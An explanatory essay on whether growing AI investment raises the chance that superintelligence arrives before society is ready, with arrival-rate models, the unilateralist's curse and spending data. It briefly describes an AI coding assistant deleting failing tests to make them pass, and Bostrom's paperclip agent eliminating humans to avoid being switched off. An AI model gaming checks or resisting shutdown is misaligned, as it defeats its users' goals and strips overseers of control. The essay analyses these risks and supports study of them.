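# Does rising investment in AI make it more likely that superintelligence arrives before society is ready?

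## Superintelligence, readiness and who says the gap is growing

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that would greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. No such system exists yet, but several companies are trying to build one, and the money, computing power and research staff going into more capable AI keep growing. Many researchers, and some of the people who run those companies, say that the means of managing superintelligence are not growing as fast. If they are right, more investment may both hasten superintelligence and raise the chance that it arrives before anyone knows how to manage it.

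### The terms

The definition of superintelligence goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that no human can beat doesn't qualify because it only plays chess, but a single system that outdid the best mathematicians, negotiators and military planners at their own work would.

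Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, is an AI system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A firm could give the same system its accounts and a patent dispute, and get work as good as the best specialists would do. Some writers set a much lower bar for AGI, so forecasts of when it will arrive are often not comparable.

Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run an AI system. Running twice as many identical chips for the same time supplies twice the compute. Effort is everything people put into building more capable AI: money, compute and researchers' work.

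Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. For example, a programmer who asks a coding assistant to make a program pass its tests wants a working program. If the assistant deletes the failing tests instead, it has followed the literal request without doing what the programmer wanted, which is a small failure of alignment.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Bostrom's best-known example, which he repeated in a blog post for Oxford University Press (2014), is a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. Even without malice, such an agent might want to eliminate humans, because they could switch it off and fewer paperclips would then exist. Bostrom thought that most possible final goals would have similar implications.

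Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which are then better at that research. For example, a model might discover a more efficient training method, which its developers might use to train a successor. The successor might then find an improvement that no human researcher would have reached for years.

Readiness means that the technical methods, institutions and agreements needed to manage superintelligence exist and work. A law contributes little to readiness if no agency has the expertise to enforce it.

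### How developers make a frontier system, and why it costs so much

A frontier AI system is one near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Developers usually make it in two main stages. In pretraining, they feed huge amounts of text, images and code to a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. For text, the network predicts what comes next, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the values slightly to reduce the errors. Over many such adjustments, the network learns grammar, facts and some capacity to reason. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a program, a person or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Will DePue, a former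 colleague of the pretraining researcher Jacob Coxon, compared pretraining to building a brain, which someone else then trains to behave in the real world.

Pretraining is expensive because it occupies thousands of specialized chips, and the power supply and buildings they need, for weeks or months. Reinforcement learning uses the same hardware, and the model must produce a great many attempts, some of them long, before the scores provide a useful signal. People also have to design the tasks and the scoring, and a badly designed scoring rule rewards the wrong behaviour. Experiments to decide how to run both stages add to the cost, and many of them fail.

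Developers keep spending because larger training runs have kept producing better models. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was an early demonstration that capability rises with the quantity of training data. This pattern is the link between money and capability, but how far it extends, and whether it extends to superintelligence, is still disputed.

### From Bostrom's book to Coxon's resignation

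The claim that society is unready for superintelligence predates most of the investment in AI. When Bostrom made it in 2014, AI companies were not yet spending huge sums on single models. He based his argument on the difficulty of the problem. In a passage from his book reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he wrote that humanity was unprepared for superintelligence and would "not be ready for a long time". He compared humanity before an intelligence explosion (rapid recursive self-improvement) to small children playing with a bomb, a line quoted in The New Yorker's profile of him, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. His main technical concern was that nobody knew how to identify a truly beneficial final goal and build the first superintelligence to have it. He acknowledged some progress, since researchers knew that several plausible-looking approaches would fail.

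Bostrom claimed that we were not ready for superintelligence, but said little about whether the gap was growing. He wrote that we have little idea when superintelligence will arrive, yet his advice depended on timing. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the last chapter of his book, he urged people to put off questions in mathematics and philosophy that can wait and to work on those, such as AI safety, where an early answer is much more valuable than a late one. He also wanted to build up a base of capable people and informed donors who could respond to new information. His related idea of differential technological development is explicitly about relative speed, and calls for slowing technologies that raise the risk of human extinction and speeding up those that reduce it. The introductory post *Differential technological development* addresses the obvious objection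 that slowing a technology is futile if people eventually build whatever is feasible. This objection applies much less to a plan to finish the safeguards first than to a plan to prevent superintelligence permanently.

The same reading group reprinted a practitioner's reply from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He said that human-level AI needed significantly different algorithms and ideas, and that working to stop AI from turning evil was like working on overpopulation on Mars. As evidence, he cited machine translation systems, which had been trained on nearly all the world's parallel English and Chinese text but still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Machine translation has since improved enough to undercut that evidence. But his inference, that more data and more machines may not help when ideas are lacking, does not depend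 on translation and still has defenders.

By 2025, large investments in AI had changed the argument about its dangers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that year. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that was working on alignment long before the boom. In the book's online supplement, under the question *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, they compare AI with other threats. Biosecurity is a serious problem, they write, but investors are not putting tens of billions of dollars into creating superviruses, and engineers are not paid salaries in the millions to design them. They add that private companies are not competing to build ever larger nuclear weapons, and that the risk of nuclear war would be much greater if they were.

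Profit explains the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine nuclear power plants that earn more the further their owners enrich the uranium, up to some unknown level at which the plants ignite the atmosphere. In their example, half a dozen companies enrich as fast as they can, each saying it would rather take part than watch. The analogy explains well why a dangerous technology might attract investment that other dangerous technologies do not. However, it assumes that the fatal threshold exists, and it covers only the money going into capability. It doesn't show how quickly readiness is improving, or how much capability or readiness a given sum buys.

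In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading developers of frontier AI, compared the pace of AI progress with the pace of policy. He wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He cited more than a decade of evidence for scaling laws, the regularities by which capability rises with computing power, and expected that if they held for another year or two, the result would probably be what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Congress can take several years to act. He worried that even the policy steps then under way were "at least a year out of step" with the technology, though he offered no measurement to support that estimate.

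Amodei's explanation of the delay is more useful than the figure. Some of the delay is deliberate, since governments hold grave powers and usually do well to use them slowly. Some of it comes from ignorance. He argues that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, and that rules written then might have imposed pointless work while missing the main dangers. He reports that Anthropic had the same trouble with its own voluntary safety policy, where a rigid list of requirements could mean spending 95% of the compliance effort on items that mattered very little. The company therefore backed transparency laws first. He called for mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold only after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had made the cybersecurity risk plain. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research,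 and the government could block a release.

If that explanation is right, part of the lag is built in, because rules take shape after a danger becomes visible and legislators then need their usual few years. As AI development speeds up, the same delay does more harm. The systems change more before they are regulated, so the gap in capability can widen even if lawmakers work as fast as they always have. In June, Amodei thought stronger measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but he warned against getting ahead of the evidence and did not conclude that development should stop.

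The argument reached the general public three months later. Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician who had read Bostrom's book at school, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reproduces much of the thread he posted on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He described Anthropic's staff as well aware of the stakes but locked in a race to get there first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He told Hindustan Times that he had once assumed governments would coordinate to slow things down if necessary.

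Coxon's testimony is good evidence of what some people inside the companies believe, but weaker evidence that they are right, and he acknowledged some of its limits. He told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals; his concern was where competitive pressure would lead. He gave up Anthropic shares that were two months from vesting, which counts in favour of his sincerity, though he kept a stake in OpenAI. In November he told the news agency AFP that recursive self-improvement might compress decades of research into months and produce highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The commentator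 Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares much of the alarm, wrote in *AI #195* the same month that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also might not.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10%. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to solve it. The percentage is his personal judgement, but his job puts him in a good position to know whether Anthropic has a plan. NDTV's *Jacob's Right* (2026) noted in its coverage of the resignation that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also warned that society is not adequately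 prepared.

Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and within days he and other heads of AI companies called for a slower pace. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Some AI enthusiasts saw the episode as a campaign for regulation that would favour the largest companies.

Some broader objections underlie these disputes. One is that money will not buy superintelligence, because reaching it requires new ideas rather than larger training runs. Another is that readiness grows along with capability, since people learn to manage powerful systems by using them and can also use them for defence. A third is that each year of delay means more deaths, because people go without the medicines and other benefits that more capable AI might bring.

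### Sooner, ever, and before readiness

People on every side of this dispute tend to conflate three claims: that investment makes superintelligence arrive sooner, that it makes superintelligence more likely to arrive at all, and that it makes superintelligence more likely to arrive before society is ready.

Investment can make superintelligence arrive sooner without making it arrive before society is ready. Suppose, for illustration, that at present levels of investment society would be ready in 2040 and superintelligence would arrive in 2045. If extra investment brought superintelligence forward to 2042, society would still be ready, but if it brought the date forward to 2038, society would not be. If the same money also paid for AI tools that sped up alignment research, and this moved readiness to 2036, society would be ready even though superintelligence arrived seven years earlier.

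Whether superintelligence ever arrives is a separate question from whether it arrives before society is ready. Someone who thinks people eventually build every feasible technology will say that investment affects when superintelligence arrives, not whether it does, but can still fear that investment will bring it before society is ready. Others may believe that a collapse in funding could prevent superintelligence altogether, because they think it would need decades of unbroken spending. The risk that it arrives before society is ready can also grow without new investment in AI, for instance if governments abandon a safety agreement on which readiness depended.

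Coxon's "end of the decade" is a claim about the date, and the supervirus comparison is about the scale of effort. Hubinger's admission describes the state of alignment, which is part of readiness, but not how fast it is improving. Among these sources, only Amodei compares the speed of AI progress with the speed of readiness, and his comparison is an impression. But whether investment leaves society unprepared depends on which comes first, superintelligence or readiness. By that standard, superintelligence in 2035 with readiness in 2034 is a better outcome than superintelligence in 2060 with readiness in 2070.

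## The argument stated exactly, with a worked model

The argument that investment makes an unready arrival more likely is a comparison of two speeds. It runs as follows:

1. More effort raises the arrival rate of superintelligence, which is the chance per year that it arrives, given that it has not arrived yet.
2. Readiness has an arrival rate of its own.
3. Effort multiplies the arrival rate of superintelligence by a larger factor than it multiplies the arrival rate of readiness.
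4. So more effort raises the chance that superintelligence arrives while society is unready.

Whether the risk rises depends on which rate grows by the larger factor, not on which gains more percentage points. Suppose more effort raised the arrival rate of superintelligence from 5% to 9% a year and that of readiness from 1% to 2%. The rate for superintelligence would gain more percentage points, but the rate for readiness would grow by a larger factor (2 rather than 1.8), so the chance that superintelligence arrives before readiness would fall slightly, from 83% to 82%.

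Concluding that AI development should slow down requires a further moral premise, roughly that a lower chance of superintelligence arriving before society is ready is worth the downsides of delay. Someone can accept the rest of the argument and reject this premise. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), the case for delay depends on whether the existential risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks. Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and argues that for people alive now, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

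### Two arrival rates

In this model, L is the arrival rate of superintelligence and R is the arrival rate of readiness. We assume for now that both rates are constant and that neither event affects the other.

An event with an arrival rate of 5% a year has a 63% chance of happening within twenty years, which is also the average wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI regulation, shows how to convert rates into probabilities. The yearly or monthly rates add up over time, and a total of H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. At 5% a year, the total is 0.5 after ten years, which gives a 39% chance, and 1 after twenty years, which gives 63%.

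On any day, the chance that superintelligence arrives is proportional to L and the chance that readiness arrives is proportional to R. If one of them arrives that day, the chance that it is superintelligence is L/(L + R). Since the rates are constant, this holds every day, so L/(L + R) is also the overall chance that superintelligence arrives before society is ready.

Suppose extra funding multiplies L by a and R by b. The odds that superintelligence arrives before society is ready were L to R and are now aL to bR, so the funding has multiplied them by a/b. They rise only if a is greater than b.

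The rates in these examples are invented for illustration. With L and R both at 5% a year, the chance that superintelligence arrives before society is ready is 50%. If funding doubles L and leaves R alone, the chance rises to 67%. If funding doubles both, the chance stays at 50%, but the average wait for whichever event comes first drops from ten years to five. The chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years and before society is ready then rises from 32% to 43%, because arrivals that would have come later now fall inside the decade. A dated warning like Coxon's can therefore become more plausible as funding grows, even if the eventual odds stay the same.

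Under this formula, the argument about investment has most force for people who think the outcome is still open, rather than for those who are most worried. Someone who puts the chance of arriving unready at 50% should expect a doubling of L to raise it to 67%, while someone who starts at 90% should expect a rise to only 95%. If society has little prospect of becoming ready, extra investment mostly makes the disaster happen sooner.

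The modeller has to choose how effort enters L. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains a model by Tom Davidson, who treated the development of AGI as a series of trials, each with the same chance of success. If each calendar year is a trial, effort makes no difference. Davidson also counted a trial for each 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years, or in the largest amount of compute used to develop an AI system. His central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute. The forecasts are out of date, but the structure is still useful. Under the compute definition, a year in which nobody trained a larger system would add no trials, so L depends on how fast spending grows as well as on how large it already is.

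### Why the form of readiness matters

A constant R means that, until readiness arrives, it has the same chance of arriving each year, as if it depended on a single breakthrough that could come at any time. But some parts of readiness probably have to come in order. Researchers need to know what makes a system controllable before a regulator can write a test for it, and states may need that test before they can check whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

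Suppose readiness needs three successive stages, each finishing at a rate of 15% a year. At L = 5%, each stage, once begun, has a 75% chance (0.15/0.20) of finishing before superintelligence arrives. The chance that all three do is 0.75 cubed, or 42%, so the chance that superintelligence arrives before society is ready is 58%.

Readiness might instead take a fixed number of years that money can't shorten, for instance because it depends on legislation and treaty negotiations. Then the chance that superintelligence arrives before society is ready is the chance that it arrives within that number of years.

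| Form of readiness | Average time needed | Chance of arriving unready at L = 5% | At L = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough, at 5% a year | 20 years | 50% | 67% |
| Three successive stages, each at 15% a year | 20 years | 58% | 78% |
| Ten fixed calendar years | 10 years | 39% | 63% |
| Twenty fixed calendar years | 20 years | 63% | 86% |

The ten-year case looks best only because ten years is a short time. If readiness takes twenty years on average in every case, the chance of arriving unready at L = 5% is lowest for a single breakthrough and highest for a fixed timetable. Unlike a fixed timetable, a breakthrough sometimes comes as early as year two or three, and early breakthroughs lower the chance of arriving unready more than late ones raise it.

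How much funding can help also depends on what readiness requires. If readiness takes a fixed number of calendar years, b stays at 1, and any funding that raises L makes an unready arrival more likely. If readiness requires several stages in succession, speeding up one leaves the others as bottlenecks. Suppose funding doubled L to 10% and also paid for enough alignment research to finish one of the three stages at once. The chance of arriving unready would still rise from 58% to 64%, because the other two stages would be no faster. A company that matches its capability spending with alignment spending may therefore be right that b is large for alignment and still make an unready arrival more likely overall.

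### Why it matters that someone will do it

L is the rate at which superintelligence arrives, whichever project builds it. If n independent projects each have a chance p of succeeding in a given period, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For ten projects with a 10% chance each, that is about 65%.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that the projects are independent. If the ten projects are fully correlated, so that they all succeed or all fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is 10%, the same as for a single project. Real projects are probably partly correlated. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current methods can produce superintelligence at all, and that if they can, each project independently has a 20% chance of doing so. Each project's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance that at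 least one succeeds is about 45%. Sceptics who think superintelligence needs ideas nobody has yet are in effect claiming that the projects are highly correlated, since ten companies missing the same idea will all fail.

Given enough time, someone might seem bound to build superintelligence. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed a general version of this idea, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He reasoned that general progress keeps making neglected technologies easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough. He thought funding could change when capabilities arrive, but not which ones arrive in the long run.

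Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort produces it. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continues. A reader can also accept the conjecture but doubt that its condition will be met, for instance because they expect civilization to collapse first.

In the model, superintelligence is certain to arrive eventually if L stays constant, but not necessarily if L falls. If L starts at 5% a year and then shrinks by a tenth every year, the rates add up to only 0.5 over all future years, and the chance that superintelligence ever arrives is about 40%. So the conjecture amounts to the claim that L does not shrink away like this. Even if that is true, it doesn't settle whether society will be ready first. Bostrom himself wrote that the results of obtaining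 all these capabilities may depend on the order in which people develop the technologies.

### The unilateralist's curse

People who are able to build something may still choose not to. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines cases where any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. In one example, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the planet still cools because one country judges that the benefits outweigh the harms and releases the particles.

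In their mathematical version, each of N agents wants to act only if the action is good for everyone. Each estimates the action's value, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful and each agent has a chance p of misjudging it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the many-projects formula, except that p is now the chance of a mistake. If the true value is −1 and errors are typically about 1 in size, a single agent would go ahead 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

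No agent in this model is selfish or has a biased estimate. The problem arises because the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome, and that estimate is usually further from the truth in a larger group.

Their remedy, the principle of conformity, is that well-meaning agents should become less willing to act alone. They could pool their information, defer to a vote or an existing institution, or demand a stronger case before acting. If the true value and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, each of two agents should act only when its own estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only when its estimate is above 1. They cite, as an example of the principle in practice, the American microbiologists who in 1974 agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following February could settle the safety rules.

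The curse also works in reverse when every party has to agree, because the most pessimistic one can block a good project. This can happen to an international agreement that takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it. Agreements are part of readiness, so having more states with a veto can lower R, just as having more developers raises L.

The curse fits AI imperfectly. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the action has the same value whoever takes it, but Coxon described colleagues at Anthropic who were in a hurry because they thought it mattered who got there first. Developers who think that way may hurry even if they all agree that superintelligence would be dangerous, and the curse does not describe this rivalry. Profit can also bias every company's estimate upwards, which would make the risk greater than the model implies. On the other hand, AI companies read the same research and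 hire from the same pool of people, so their errors are probably correlated, which weakens the curse as it weakens the many-projects calculation.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument, that much recognized progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, builds on this objection by listing forces that already hold individuals back, such as conformity, loyalty and punishment. It gives most weight to the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, thinks institutions usually contain the problem. For example, a researcher who wrongly forwards a drug molecule as promising does little harm, because many later stages of testing can catch the mistake. But he makes an exception for rare disasters,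 badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups.

### Do high entry costs change this?

Geoengineering is a natural example of the curse because it is cheap. Armstrong points out that most cities could probably afford it. Training a frontier AI system costs far more, which limits the number of projects, and a smaller n seems at first to weaken both calculations.

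Having fewer developers weakens these arguments less than one might expect. Cutting the number of agents from twenty to five lowers the chance that one of them wrongly goes ahead from 97% to 58%, but the harmful outcome is still more likely than not. In the many-projects calculation, the effect depends on whether high costs reduce total effort or only concentrate it. If there are three projects with a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27%. But if the money that would have supported ten such projects goes to three large ones, and each then has a 30% chance, the total is 66%, about the same as with the ten small projects.

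Entry costs may also fall. *Superintelligence 27*, the reading group's summary of an earlier chapter of Bostrom's book, reports that he expected better hardware to bring machine intelligence sooner, let brute force replace understanding, and give small projects a better chance. He thought small projects were less likely to be careful about safety. So far, entry costs at the frontier have risen instead. Gan cites an estimate that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If that continues, only a few organizations will be able to build the first superintelligence, and society has to be ready before that one arrives.

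High costs therefore somewhat weaken the many-projects argument, provided they reduce total effort, but they do little to limit the curse. They may help most with coordination, because five developers are few enough to meet in one room. They are a weaker answer to the completion conjecture, because a ban that works when only five organizations can afford a training run will be much harder to enforce once five thousand can.

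### What the model leaves out

L and R are unlikely to stay constant. For instance, recursive self-improvement would make L rise, perhaps steeply. Gan models the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In this scenario, research using the same compute is ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start.

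If L rises over time, extra effort can do harm by making the rise come sooner. Suppose that L is zero for ten years and 10% a year afterwards, while R is 5% a year throughout. Readiness then has a ten-year head start, and the chance that superintelligence arrives before society is ready is 40%, compared with 67% if L had been 10% from the beginning. If extra effort now cuts the head start to five years, the chance rises to 52%. Comparing only today's rates would miss this increase, because they are the same in both cases, as are the later rates.

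The assumption that the two events are independent is also doubtful, since capability may itself produce readiness. In the extreme case, the essential safety work cannot begin until nearly superintelligent systems exist to study. If L and R were equal from that point on, the chance of arriving unready would be 50% whether the point came in five years or in fifty, and earlier delay would achieve nothing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to think haste may still be harmful. When developers race, they spend less time at each level of capability, so they have less chance to learn from their current systems. Competition also draws both human and AI labour away from safety research. If capability helps produce readiness but racing hinders it, L and R are linked in opposite directions, and we would need to find out which link is stronger.

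Readiness is also likely to be gradual rather than all or nothing. *Against racing to AGI* uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which safety research extends a "safety range" and AI research in general pushes forward a capability frontier. Society is unready to the extent that the frontier is beyond the range. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the chance of a safe AGI rises from almost zero towards certainty with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. The simplest curve of that shape is 1 − e^(−Rt), which is also the chance that an event with a constant arrival rate R has happened by time t. So the all-or-nothing model can give the right average even if readiness is gradual.

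It does less well if danger is spread out over time. Gan separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of each step to a stronger model, which depends only on the size of the step. Safety knowledge builds up gradually and reduces both. In the scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator's limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes about 17 months. These numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, and if the true figure were half what the scenario assumes, the same protection would take nearly three years.

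## Whether money and effort bring superintelligence closer

The argument's first premise is that more effort raises the arrival rate of superintelligence, meaning its chance of arriving in a given year. For that to be true, money has to buy chips and researchers' time, these have to produce more capable systems, and that kind of progress has to lead to superintelligence. There is good evidence that money buys compute and that more compute makes systems more capable, but much less evidence that this progress will lead to superintelligence.

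### Where the money goes

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, spend more on AI data centres than anyone else. Their combined capital spending (spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and machines) was $410 billion in 2025, according to Banker's *Технологичните компании ще похарчат 725 млрд. долара за изкуствен интелект* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. After their first-quarter results in April 2026, they planned to spend $725 billion that year, 77% more. By the end of October, Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put their plans at $720 billion to $740 billion. He counted more than $210 billion of spending in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies have indicated that they will spend more again in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

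These totals overstate what goes into frontier AI. Only $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter went to its cloud business, which also runs ordinary software for its customers. Part of the growth comes from higher prices. Meta raised its budget in April partly because components had become more expensive, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. *拆解科技巨頭最新財報*, by 劉 for a Taiwanese financial news site, reported that a shortage of memory chips was also pushing up hardware costs. Some capacity also arrives late regardless of budget. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers had fallen behind.

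The companies that train frontier models rent much of their compute and pay for it with revenue and investors' money. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic paid almost $9 billion for computing capacity and infrastructure, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Its revenue grew faster. It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as in the same period of 2025, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026), and by the end of October its annualised revenue was $81 billion. OpenAI's figures are less certain. In October, a Reuters source said OpenAI had told investors that its annualised revenue was $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln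 in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment.

In November 2026 Anthropic became the first developer of frontier models to sell shares to the public. The sale raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. A private placement with companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia was to bring in another $26 billion. Nearly all the money went to Anthropic, since its founders sold only about 23 million of the 980 million shares, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price. Together, the public sale and private placement would cover about an eighth of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing capacity and infrastructure, of which about $70 billion falls due within a year. When the company listed, Amodei pledged to take as long as necessary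 over safety, so it may not use all this money to train models faster.

The sale took place during a sharp fall in AI shares. Seven large technology companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value in about six weeks, according to an AFP analysis in The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026), and on 20 November the Nasdaq index fell 5.28%, wiping out its gains for the year. Analysts blamed doubts about whether the spending would pay off, local ballot measures restricting data centres, and the sudden resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who returned less than two weeks later. Nvidia's troubles spread because it finances data centres that buy its chips, according to Khaleej Times' *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO's exit deepens sector selloff* (2026).

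Lenders' behaviour probably affects how much compute gets built more than share prices do. According to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing*, bonds that the cloud company CoreWeave had issued in April were trading at about 72 cents on the dollar by late November. The four big spenders' combined free cash flow, the cash left over after capital spending, was $62 billion in the year to September, down from $209 billion a year before. The spending planned for 2027 will therefore depend more on borrowing, just as lenders are getting nervous. A slump could slow the supply of new compute, but the existing data centres would remain.

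### From compute to capability

Most of what a developer spends on research compute pays for testing ideas rather than training the models it releases. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by You (2025) that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute on final training runs and the other 90% on experiments.

All the inputs have grown quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, and staff at the frontier companies two- to threefold in recent years. Researchers have also learned to get the same result from less compute, which economists call a rise in algorithmic efficiency. For example, matching the 2019 model GPT-2 at predicting text took 700 times less training compute in 2026 than in 2019, an improvement of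 about 2.5-fold a year. Compute and efficiency multiply each other, so a developer with four times the compute and methods three times as efficient gets the benefit of twelve times the compute.

Capability is harder to measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many tests into a single scale, so researchers can compare models that have no tests in common. Across many orders of magnitude of training compute, the index has risen by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase, about 15 points by the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use.

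The evaluation organization METR uses a more intuitive measure, the time horizon. If a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, its time horizon is one hour. Between 2019 and early 2025, the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months. But METR's longest tasks take a person 16 hours, and METR warns against using them to estimate longer horizons.

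Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, raises a more basic objection. He compares the time horizon to mean time between failures, an engineering measure that can rise without limit when a machine becomes perfectly reliable at one narrow job. A model that never made a mistake on METR's tasks would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be poor at learning on the job, learning from few examples or having original ideas, because the tasks don't test these abilities. A rising horizon is good evidence that models are becoming more useful, but weaker evidence that they are approaching superintelligence.

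### Correlation and cause

Investment, compute and capability have risen together, but any two quantities that grow exponentially will be closely correlated, whether or not one causes the other. Capability also drives investment, because better models earn more revenue and attract more investors, who then pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model. Anthropic could raise $81 billion partly because its models were already selling well.

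Training experiments give better evidence. Researchers train a series of models by the same method, vary the compute, and measure how well each model predicts text. Scaling laws rest on these experiments, so it is fairly clear that extra compute improves prediction. It is much less clear how far money speeds up the discovery of new methods. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for a lack of experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could answer this question by randomly varying the labour and compute it gives its teams, though they admit this would be expensive.

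How much slower would progress be with less money? A rough answer comes from splitting the growth into its parts. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use three annual rates, based mostly on trends up to the early 2020s:

- Better algorithms make each unit of compute go 2.8 times as far.
- Better chips provide 1.4 times as much compute per dollar.
- The largest developers spend 3.57 times as much on compute.

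Together these multiply effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) by about 14 each year. If spending stayed flat, effective compute would grow about 3.9-fold each year. Since Epoch's index rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, the index would rise at about 52% of its former pace. A level of capability that would have taken five years to reach would take nearly ten.

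That estimate probably overstates how fast AI would progress with low spending, because better algorithms also come from paid researchers running expensive experiments. If flat budgets also halved the rate of algorithmic progress, the overall pace would fall to about a third. Either way, more money seems to bring a given level of capability closer, and holding budgets flat would delay it but not prevent it.

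### Why each gain costs more

Extra compute buys less and less improvement in text prediction. Gundlach and colleagues use the formula L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7, where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training and L is the loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting text. No amount of compute removes the 1.7. The rest shrinks by about 30% with each tenfold increase in compute, as these values from the formula show:

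| Training compute (operations) | Loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.904 | |
| 10^25 | 1.843 | 0.061 |
| 10^26 | 1.800 | 0.043 |
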